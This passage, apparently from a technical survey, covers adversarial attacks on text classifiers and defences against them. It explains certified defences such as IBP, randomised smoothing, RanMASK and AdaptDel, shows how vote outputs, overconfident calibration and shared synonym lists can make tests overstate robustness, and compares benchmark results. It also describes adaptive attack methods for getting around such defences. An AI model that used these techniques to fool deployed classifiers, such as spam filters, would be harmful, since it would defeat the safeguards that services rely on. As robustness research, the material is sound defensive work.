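Jia and colleagues begin training with tiny boxes and enlarge them as training proceeds, because using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also train an extra layer that transforms each word's embedding before the program draws the box, so the network can arrange synonyms more compactly. Without this layer, certified accuracy on IMDB never exceeded 52.2%.

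### Proofs for film reviews

Jia and colleagues took up to eight near neighbours of each word as its synonyms and let the attacker replace every word at once. A language model removed replacements that made the text too implausible. Under these rules, the median IMDB review has 10<sup>31</sup> versions. For comparison, they trained a second network on the original reviews plus four random synonym variants of each. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews:

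| Training method | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two measurements place the IBP classifier's true robustness within a range of one percentage point. The augmented classifier's is only known to be between 0.3% and 35.2%. Augmentation worked better on the short sentences of SNLI than it had on the earlier task, though still less well than IBP. A simple network trained with augmentation reached 68.5% under the genetic attack, compared with 75.0% for IBP. But IBP could certify only 7.7% of the augmented network's answers.

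Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB network labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. But certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

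Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler way to get a guarantee, by giving all linked synonyms the same embedding, much as RobEn gives similar spellings the same code. However, chains of near neighbours would have merged 19,122 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Because their box allows every word to change, it is far too large for an attacker who can make only three typos. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found a smaller region for that case. Let $x$ be the embedding of the original text, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes that two separate typos make to it. The version with both typos is then

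$$x + a + b = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2b)$$

which is the midpoint between two points that each contain a single typo at double strength. By the same reasoning, the convex hull of the original and all single typos at triple strength contains every version with up to three typos. The program only has to pass these points through the first layer to get its intervals.

All of these networks are shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificate on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

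### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the label with the most votes. If an edit can affect only a limited share of the copies, it cannot overturn a large enough majority. The proof uses only the votes, not bounds traced through the network, so it works for a network of any depth.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) alters the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. If an attacker changes "dull" to "flat" and the two words share most of their synonyms, random copies of the original and edited reviews will often be identical, so the vote can change only slightly. Ye and colleagues describe SAFER as the first method to give a large model such as BERT a practically meaningful certified accuracy.

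Replacing words with random synonyms can make a text harder to classify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in its tests as robustness rose. The paper attributes the drop to the chains of synonyms, which link many unrelated words. It proposes a competing method, CISS, and reports a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp.

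Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide words instead of replacing them. Their method, RanMASK, needs no synonym set, because a masked word has no influence on the label whatever the attacker changed it to. If a text has $h$ words, the attacker edits $d$ of them and each copy leaves $k$ words visible, the probability that a copy shows at least one edited word is

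$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

An AG News item has 44 words on average. With about 90% of them masked, 4 stay visible. If the attacker has edited 3 words, then

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{41}{4} \Big/ \binom{44}{4} \approx 0.254$$

The other 74.6% of copies hide all three edits, so they are identical to copies of the original item and get the same labels. In the worst case, the edits change the labels of 25.4% of the copies from right to wrong. The correct class keeps its majority if its probability on copies of the original is above 0.5 + 0.254 = 0.754. With five edits, the threshold rises to 0.894. With seven, more than half of the copies show an edited word, so this argument can't certify anything.

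There are 135,751 ways to choose 4 visible words out of 44, so Zeng and colleagues estimate the probability of a correct label from 5,000 random copies. If the classifier labels 4,000 of them correctly, the probability is above 0.79 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify the label against three edits. Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

Zeng and colleagues use a lower threshold for the certificates they report. The classifier would mislabel some of the copies that show an edited word even without the attack, so the attacker gains nothing from those. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of all copies showing an edited word that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and estimate $\beta$ by the correct class's overall probability. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.754 to 0.670.

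The estimate works for words chosen at random, but an attacker would choose the words that matter most. Copies that show those words are probably correct more often than average, which would raise both $\beta$ and the true threshold. The published certificates may therefore overstate the guarantee, and only the version with $\beta = 1$ is safe for every choice of words.

The table shows how many arbitrary word changes RanMASK could certify a RoBERTa classifier to withstand for more than half of the texts, according to Zeng and colleagues.

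| Share of words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, words certified | SST2, clean accuracy | SST2, words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Almost any handful of words from a news item reveals its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word. If that word is "love" and the program masks 90% of the sentence, nine in ten masked copies contain no evidence of the sentiment. Gietz and Kalita's MaskPure refills the masks before classification, but this did not extend the guarantee. With 60% or 70% of the words masked, MaskPure certified two words on AG News, the same number as RanMASK, with slightly lower clean accuracy.

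### Insertions and deletions

RanMASK's guarantee covers only edits that keep the number of words the same. It doesn't cover a stray space that splits "foolish" into "f oolish", or an added sentence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers against any mix of word insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a given total. Splitting "foolish" counts as two edits, one replacement and one insertion.

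Their copies have words deleted at random instead of masked, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. If the program deletes each word with a probability of 0.9 and the attacker inserts three words, all three disappear from 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 72.9% of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the original. If the correct class has probability $p$ on copies of the original, it has a probability of at least $0.729p$ after the attack, which is a majority if $p$ is above 0.686. For three replacements, $p$ must be above 0.771, because each one removes an original word as well as adding a new one.

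CERT-ED, an earlier method from the same group, deletes the same share of words from every text. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of long texts, which can usually spare more words. On IMDB, it leaves about 23 words in a typical copy, so it deletes 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word one. Because the deletion rate depends on length, inserting a word changes the rate, and most of the paper's mathematics deals with this. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches the training data for the best number of remaining words at each text length.

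The classifier in these tests is the base version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. Certified accuracy depends on how many edits the certificate has to cover, and Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues plot it as curves. They also give the average number of edits certified per text, counting misclassified texts as zero. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then this average.

| Dataset | No defence | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
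|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

On Yelp, the methods certified no more than half of the reviews against a single edit. On IMDB, the reported sizes of the certified regions imply that AdaptDel certified at least half of the reviews against any two edits. Results were best for spam detection, probably because a few words are often enough to identify a spam email.

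The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. Each additional edit multiplies that number by about ten million, so an improvement of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more certified edits.

These certificates need a lot of computation. The copies are short, but the program classifies 1,000 of them to choose a label and 4,000 more to certify it. A service that doesn't need a proof for each text can skip the second batch.

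*Text-CRS* (2023) measures synonym swaps by size, counting a close synonym as a smaller change than a distant one. Its guarantee covers swaps whose total size stays within a limit. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues object that guarantees of this kind typically don't cover even one arbitrary word edit.

### Edits outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only the edits in its perturbation set. For IBP and SAFER, these are replacements from a list that the defender chose in advance, so both methods depend on the synonym set as much as DNE and ASCC do. Jia and colleagues certified against at most eight replacements per word, while TextFooler can try 50. If the attacker uses one word outside the list, the proof no longer applies, although the classifier may still give the right answer.

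The guarantees of RanMASK and AdaptDel hold for any replacement word, but only for a few edits. The benchmark lets an attacker change about 13 words in an average AG News item, while RanMASK's certificates for most items cover no more than five changed words. For an average IMDB review, the benchmark allows 21 changed words, and AdaptDel certifies about three edits. Inserting a 20-word advertisement takes 20 edits, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing the meaning.

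A perturbation set can also include edits that change the correct label. Changing two words turns "A dull film with a clumsy plot" into "A gripping film with a clever plot". If a classifier labels the first review negative and is certified against any two word replacements, it is guaranteed to label the second negative too, which is wrong. For sentiment in short texts, a guarantee against arbitrary replacements can therefore be a defect. Restricting replacements to synonym lists reduces this risk, but automatically generated lists still contain some words that change the meaning.

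A certificate also doesn't show that a label is correct, because the same calculation can certify a wrong label as easily as a right one. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from their counts because they know the correct labels of their test texts, but a service that receives a new review doesn't know its correct label.

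## How a test can overstate robustness

Most defences come without a certificate, so the evidence for them is that an attack program tried to fool the classifier and often failed. This proves only that the edits it tried did not change the label. To conclude that the classifier is robust, a developer also has to assume three things:

- The classifier's scores would have led the attack to a harmful edit if one existed.
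- The defender did not know in advance which edits the attacker would use.
- The search was thorough and suited to the defence.

If any of these is false, accuracy under attack can be high even though the classifier is easy to fool. A test can also understate robustness by counting edits that changed a text's correct label as successful attacks.

### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

MaskPure appeared much stronger against TextFooler when it returned less informative scores. Li and colleagues found the same effect in their 2021 benchmark with SAFER, which puts random synonyms into each copy of a text, and RanMASK, which hides random words. On AG News, they used 100 copies of each text and returned either the average class scores or each class's share of the votes.

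These are the accuracies under TextFooler, which cut undefended BERT to 19.1%:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy was the same under both rules. The invented attack on "A dull film with a clumsy plot" shows where the extra points come from. The attacker kept "flat" because it lowered the probability of "negative". Suppose the classifier returns vote shares instead. If every copy still predicts "negative" with "flat" or any other replacement for "dull", the share stays at 1 and TextFooler leaves "dull" in place. The same can happen with "clumsy". The search then fails, although "A flat film with a graceless plot" might still turn most of the copies to "positive".

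The size of the gains supports this explanation. Copies made by SAFER, or with 5% of the words masked, differ little from the original text, so the votes are nearly unanimous and the attacker learns almost nothing from them. With 90% of the words masked, the votes are split more often, so the vote share still changes when the text is edited. In that case, voting added only 10 points.

A developer could hamper TextFooler in much the same way by making undefended BERT return only its label. SAFER's extra 47 points are therefore poor evidence that its labels are more stable. Hiding the scores makes a real attacker's work harder, but it protects the classifier only if the attacker has no other method. Li and colleagues advise researchers to report results with averaged scores when they want to show that a defence works.

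### Overconfident classifiers

A classifier can also hide the attacker's progress while returning ordinary probabilities, if those probabilities are extreme enough. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by changing a single number, the temperature $T$ in the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

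Ordinary classifiers use a temperature of $T = 1$. With scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.88 at this temperature, 0.55 at $T = 10$ and 0.999999998 at $T = 0.1$. Changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest score, so every text keeps the same label.

Suppose an edit narrows the gap between the two scores from 2 to 1.8. At $T = 1$ the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.86, and the attacker knows the edit helps. At $T = 0.1$ both probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 in the 32-bit numbers neural networks commonly use.

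Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model similar in design to BERT, on single film-review sentences and made an overconfident copy by lowering the temperature. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%. The two classifiers give every text the same label, so any edit that fools one also fools the other, and the entire gain comes from disrupting the attacks' search for such edits.

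The disruption begins when TextFooler ranks the words. Its rankings for the two classifiers had an average correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. TextFooler therefore spends much of its search on the wrong words.

Extreme underconfidence can have a similar effect. When the researchers raised the temperature until both classes had a probability of almost exactly 50%, accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 21.0% on film reviews. But on AG News, which has four classes, an underconfident copy of the model reached 59.2%.

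### Recalibrating before the attack

To get around this, a tester can set a sensible temperature before running the attack. The tester takes a set of texts $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$ and finds the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

The attack program then searches for edits that fool the recalibrated copy, and the tester submits the edited texts to the original classifier. For the overconfident DeBERTa, this brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%.

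The method worked less well on the underconfident copy, where accuracy was 21.9%. Raina and colleagues therefore also tried running trial attacks at different temperatures and keeping the temperature at which the attack did best. This lowered accuracy to 17.8% here too, but it takes longer and sends the classifier many similar queries, which a commercial service might notice and block.

Both methods need the raw scores $z_k$. A developer testing a defence has them and can recalibrate easily. An outside attacker who sees only probabilities rounded to 1 can't recover the scores, so an overconfident classifier may be somewhat harder to attack in practice, though this protection, as with voting, comes from the service hiding information.

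A developer can accidentally produce an overconfident classifier. Raina and colleagues found this while testing Danskin's Descent Direction, an adversarial training method from image classification that seemed to triple accuracy under TextFooler. They traced the gain to gradient normalisation, a step in the code that rescales each gradient to a fixed length before the weights change. Even without adversarial training, this step made DeBERTa 99.96% confident on average. Because the updates no longer shrink as the loss falls, training probably keeps pushing the classifier's scores apart after the classifier has fitted the training texts.

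The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on the film-review sentences, before and after recalibration:

| Training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 54.3% | 15.1% |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Recalibration does not reduce every defence's score. It changed the TextFooler results for PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and data augmentation, all used without gradient normalisation, by less than 0.1 points, so their smaller gains were not due to overconfidence. Very high average confidence is a useful warning sign. The ordinary DeBERTa was 97.1% confident on unedited sentences and 86.0% on edited ones, while the overconfident copy was above 99.9% on both.

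### Raising the temperature in training

Raina and colleagues also propose a high temperature as a defence, but only during training. At a training temperature of 10, the classifier needs a gap of 20 between its scores to reach the probability that a gap of 2 would normally give, so it learns to push the scores further apart. The paper suggests that the wider gaps make it harder for an attacker to change the label.

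Wider gaps between scores cannot by themselves make a classifier more robust. If training multiplied every score by ten, it would also multiply the effect of every edit by ten, and the same edits would still change the label. But the classifier would be extremely confident once the temperature returned to 1. Any robustness gain must come from something else the classifier learns, and a tester has to recalibrate the classifier to measure it.

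DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 had an accuracy under TextFooler of 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% afterwards. The same training at a temperature of 1 gave 18.8% after recalibration, so about 8 of the apparent 38 points of improvement were real. Results varied by several points between training runs, however. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

The benefit did not extend to every dataset. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

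Wang and Lin tested this defence at a training temperature of 10 in their 2025 benchmark, and it far outscored the older defences on ordinary classification tasks. Their paper describes no recalibration before the attacks. On single film-review sentences, the defence added 31 to 38 points to the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues tested the same three models on the same dataset and at the same training temperature, and after recalibration the gains were only 4 to 5 points.

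The two sets of results are not directly comparable, since undefended BERT scored 3.9% in one paper and 21.0% in the other. But the gains differ so much that much of this defence's lead in the benchmark may be illusory. Wang and Lin credit the defence with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but the tests with DeBERTa show that it can also create that illusion. Until someone repeats the benchmark with recalibration, its scores for temperature training are weak evidence of robustness.

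The same doubt applies to their own variant, TTSO++, which sets the temperature separately for each text:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. With two classes it cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, and TTSO++ is almost the same as using a fixed temperature of 10 on these tasks. Attacks on it also took more queries. The benchmark counts this as a sign of robustness, but an attack may also need more queries because it has lost its guidance.

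### A defender who knows the attacker's words

SAFER, DNE and ASCC have an advantage if they train with the same synonyms that the attacker uses. Li and colleagues measured it on AG News by testing each defence under TextFooler, first with its own synonym list and then with the attacker's:

| Defence | Own list | Attacker's list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

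SAFER appears to add 27.5 points to undefended BERT's accuracy when it uses the attacker's list, but more than half of that gain disappears when the defender has to use a different list. DNE and ASCC also lose more than half of their gains. Sharing the list lowered clean accuracy by between half a point and one point.

Even the lower figures may overstate how robust these defences are. The attacker's vocabulary contained 69.7% of the defender's words, and for those words the two lists overlapped heavily. A spammer who used slang or invented terms might share far fewer words with the defender.

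A test with a shared list is still useful for measuring whether a method can protect a classifier against a known set of replacements, which is also what a certificate for a synonym set covers. The result does not show that the classifier is robust to synonym swaps in general.

Data augmentation can give the defender a similar advantage if the same attack program generates both the training and test texts. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on texts edited by DeepWordBug. The model's accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler it rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

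### Attacks that do not adapt

TextFooler's designers built it to fool ordinary classifiers. When it fails against a defended one, the defence may have made harmful edits rarer or may only have broken one of the program's assumptions. Recalibration is a simple adaptive attack, and several other defences suggest an equally direct response:

| Defence | Why a standard attack may fail | How an attacker can adapt |
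|---|---|---|
| Votes over altered copies | Small gains do not change the vote share | Follow the average score, or use an attack that needs only labels |
| Random noise in each query | The same text gets a different score each time | Submit each version several times and average the scores |
| Replacement of rare words | The filter undoes unusual substitutes | Choose common substitutes |
| Rewriting before classification | Some edits disappear before they reach the classifier | Search for edits that survive rewriting |
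| Training on strings at the end of a text | The classifier gives less weight to the end | Put the string somewhere else |

Testing a defence only on edits that fooled another classifier can overstate its robustness. Raina and colleagues tested TextFooler's edits against an ordinary DeBERTa on an overconfident one trained with Danskin's Descent Direction. The overconfident classifier labelled 52.5% of the edited texts correctly, close to its 56.5% under direct attack. After recalibration, its accuracy under direct attack fell to 18.4%, so the edits made against the ordinary classifier had missed most of its weaknesses.

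An attack suited to the defence can still be too weak and miss edits that fool the classifier. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues showed this for HotFlip by checking every allowed combination of typos. Few perturbation sets are small enough to check completely, so a tester normally has to run several kinds of search and give each enough time.

The 2021 benchmark deliberately limits the number of queries an attacker can send. Li and colleagues argue that almost no classifier can stay accurate when an attacker can send a very large number of them. They also tried two attacks that recombine many edited texts, including a genetic algorithm, but these were slow and did poorly within the query limit, so the main results cover only greedy attacks. The limit is reasonable for a service that can block a user who sends thousands of versions of one message. A developer can learn much less from these results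 about an attacker who has a copy of the model and can query it without restriction.

How much a tester should know about the defence is debatable. One reason to test with full knowledge is that a service can't be sure its methods will stay secret, and an attacker may be able to learn about them by trial and error. Such a test also shows whether training has made the classifier itself more stable. But it may seem too pessimistic, because it gives the tester raw scores and details of the defence, while real attackers often see only a label. The most useful papers would report results with and without this knowledge, because the difference shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

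Adaptive attacks can disprove a claim of robustness but can't prove it, because a classifier that withstands them may still fail against a better attack designed later.

### Successful edits that change the meaning

Tests can also make a classifier look weaker than it is, because an attack program records a success even when its edit has changed the correct label.

Automatic similarity checks do not reliably prevent edits from changing a text's correct label. The experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues is a better guide to how often this happens than the study by Morris and colleagues, because the judges in the Morris study rated meaning, which can change without changing the label. Participants in the Dyrmishi experiment were about a fifth less likely to give the expected label to a text edited by BERT-Attack than to an unedited one.

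A tester can allow for such edits. Let $a$ be the accuracy under attack, $s$ the share of all test texts on which the attack succeeded, and $q$ the share of those successes in which the edit changed the correct label. The attack has then found genuine errors on only $s(1-q)$ of the texts. If the classifier got the other texts right before the attack, or was wrong on them from the start, the upper bound on its accuracy rises from $a$ to

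$$a + qs$$

On IMDB, BERT-Attack cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 5.8% in the 2021 benchmark and succeeded on about 86% of all texts. If a fifth of those successes changed the text's correct label, the bound on BERT's accuracy rises to about 23%. BERT would still be very fragile, but its accuracy would be about four times the published figure. The one-fifth estimate comes from a study with other texts and settings, so this calculation is only an illustration.

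These errors may also distort comparisons between defences. To fool a stronger classifier, a greedy attack has to replace more words and accept poorer synonyms. More of the attack's successes may then involve a changed meaning, and the test would underrate the strongest defences most. However, a classifier that ignores a word such as "not" can score well by keeping a label that is no longer correct. Li and colleagues used the same similarity threshold for all the defences, but a program measured the similarity, and the benchmark includes no human ratings to show how large either effect is.

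### What a sound test reports

- What the attacker can see, with results for averaged scores as well as votes or labels.
- The classifier's average confidence, and its accuracy under attack after recalibration.
- How far the defender's synonyms and training edits overlap with the attacker's, with results for an attack the defender did not prepare for.
- At least one adaptive attack, run afresh on the finished system, including any filter.
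- The search method and query limit, and how accuracy changes as the limit rises.
- The share of successful edits that keep the correct label according to human readers, measured separately for each defence and compared with their answers on unedited texts.
- The number of test texts and training runs, with a margin of error.

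## The defences compared on accuracy, robustness and cost

The main results of the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues cover eleven defences applied to BERT. Defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list, and predictions were combined by averaging scores instead of counting votes. Two of the defences, TA-VAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training) and InfoBERT, are variants of adversarial training on embeddings. InfoBERT adds penalties from information theory to discourage the model from keeping unnecessary detail about the text.

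| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation with attack outputs | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
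| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
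| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Each score is based on 1,000 attacked texts, so a gap of less than about four points between two defences could be due to chance. FreeLB++ has a clear lead under TextFooler on both datasets, but much of the rest of the ranking changes with the dataset or the attack.

### Two reversals

Under TextFooler, augmentation beats FreeLB on AG News, with 38.6% to 31.6%, but loses to it on IMDB, with 19.0% to 29.4%. The length of the texts probably explains much of this. An average news item has about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> edited versions within the benchmark's limits. For an average review, with 21 of its 208 words changed, the number is

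$$\binom{208}{21} \times 50^{21} \approx (3.3 \times 10^{28}) \times (4.8 \times 10^{35}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{64}$$

An edited copy of a review therefore covers a far smaller share of the edits an attacker could make. FreeLB perturbs every text afresh at each training step, so it doesn't depend on a stock of edited copies. The datasets also differ in task, so length may not be the whole explanation.

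Augmentation's lead on AG News also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB is one point ahead, effectively a tie. On IMDB under the same attack, augmentation scores 7.4%, hardly distinguishable from undefended BERT's 5.8%.

FreeLB++ and RanMASK also switch order on AG News depending on the attack. FreeLB++ leads by 13.6 points under TextFooler but trails by 7.7 points under BERT-Attack (41.8% to 49.5%). BERT-Attack's substitutes may lie farther from the original words in the classifier's embedding space than TextFooler's synonyms do. If so, FreeLB++ has trained on fewer points near BERT-Attack's substitutes, whereas their distance doesn't matter when RanMASK masks them.

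Part of RanMASK's lead may also come from the random variation in its scores between queries. BERT-Attack used 662 queries per text against RanMASK and 386 against FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB++ is ahead again, by 39.9% to 36.0%, but that gap is within the margin of error.

### A second benchmark, mostly on short texts

Wang and Lin chose only defences that need no synonym list and work with any network. They used six datasets: two of single sentences from film reviews, one of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, one of inference pairs, and two of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have 109 to 184 million parameters, and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million.

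Besides PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT, the benchmark includes methods that change the training loss without searching for perturbations. Label smoothing replaces the label vector $y$, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere, with

$$y' = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. Under ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two class scores grows. With these smoothed labels, it is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, so the classifier has no reason to become extremely confident. Wang and Lin tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and also an adversarial variant that modifies label smoothing to account for adversarial perturbations.

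Flooding-X discourages overconfidence by keeping the training loss near a chosen level $b$. In the basic flooding method, the loss becomes

$$L' = \lvert L - b\rvert + b$$

When $L$ falls below $b$, reducing $L'$ means raising $L$ again. At $b = 0.1$, the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class stays around 0.90.

These are the results on SST2. The last two columns give accuracy under TextFooler for the other models.

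| Defence | BERT, clean | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, TextBugger | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| TA-VAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 11.6% | 22.2% |
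| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| Temperature training | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 45.6% | 55.0% |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 56.1% |

FreeLB raises BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.57%, while temperature training raises it to 41.63%. Much of that lead may not be real, since Wang and Lin describe no recalibration, and temperature training does not lead on every task. On the inference pairs of SciTail, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler is 44.5% without a defence, 52.0% with temperature training and 52.2% with TA-VAT. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, RoBERTa scores 58.0% without a defence, 59.2% with temperature training and 62.3% with TA-VAT.

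Label smoothing is the strongest of the other defences on SST2, although neither of its two versions is consistently better. It keeps the model's confidence moderate, so it is less likely than temperature training to hide the confidence changes that guide the attack. A test with recalibration would still be needed to confirm the gain.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the same defence can score differently in similar tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, attacked BERT on SST2 with the same program as the benchmark, and the two papers share two authors. Flooding-X scored 4.1% in their paper and 11.6% in the benchmark, while FreeLB scored 10.8% in their paper and 8.6% in the benchmark.

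### Why FreeLB's gains differ so much

In the 2021 benchmark, FreeLB adds 12.5 points under TextFooler on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB. In the 2025 benchmark, it adds 2.0 on SST2. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| Setting | 2021 benchmark | 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | News items and long reviews | Sentences, sentence pairs and questions |
| Attacked texts | 1,000 per dataset | The whole test or validation set |
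| Attack limits | At most 30% or 10% of words changed, with a query limit | The attack programs' default settings |
| Models | BERT | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3 |
| Defences | Includes synonym-based methods, copies and FreeLB++ | Only methods that need no synonyms and suit any network |

The default settings probably gave the 2025 attacks more freedom to rewrite a sentence. Wang and Lin's use of five short steps for PGD and FreeLB may also matter, but it can't be the only reason for the smaller gains, because the gains of unrelated defences also shrink. For example, SAFER raises accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 39.5% on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark, while Wang and colleagues measured a rise from 6.3% to 7.6% on SST2.

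Short texts aren't always so hard to defend. Wang and colleagues also used SUBJ, a set of single sentences that a classifier must label as subjective or objective. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on SUBJ under TextFooler from 25.3% to 44.4%. Perhaps a subjective style shows in many words, whereas sentiment often depends on one or two that an attacker can replace. A developer can't assume that a ranking from one task will hold for another, even if the texts are equally long.

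### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Some image classification researchers have argued that the most accurate classifier may not be the most robust one, however good the training method. In a simplified version of the argument, each input contains one strong cue, which the attacker can't change and which points to the correct label 90% of the time, and 101 weak cues, each independently correct 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak cues is correct for about 98% of inputs.

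Now suppose the attacker can tamper with the weak cues so that each is correct only 40% of the time. The majority vote is then correct for about 2% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is correct for 90% with or without an attack. No training method can achieve both 98% accuracy without an attack and 90% under attack. If the strong cue points to "negative" and most weak cues to "positive", the input could be an unusual positive or an attacked negative, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

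This argument fits images well, because a slight change to every pixel can shift thousands of weak cues at once. A text attacker changes a limited number of words and, ideally, replaces them with synonyms. A classifier that learns to treat "dull" and "flat" alike in film reviews loses little useful evidence. The argument shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some data and some perturbation sets, but not that current text classifiers have reached the point where they do.

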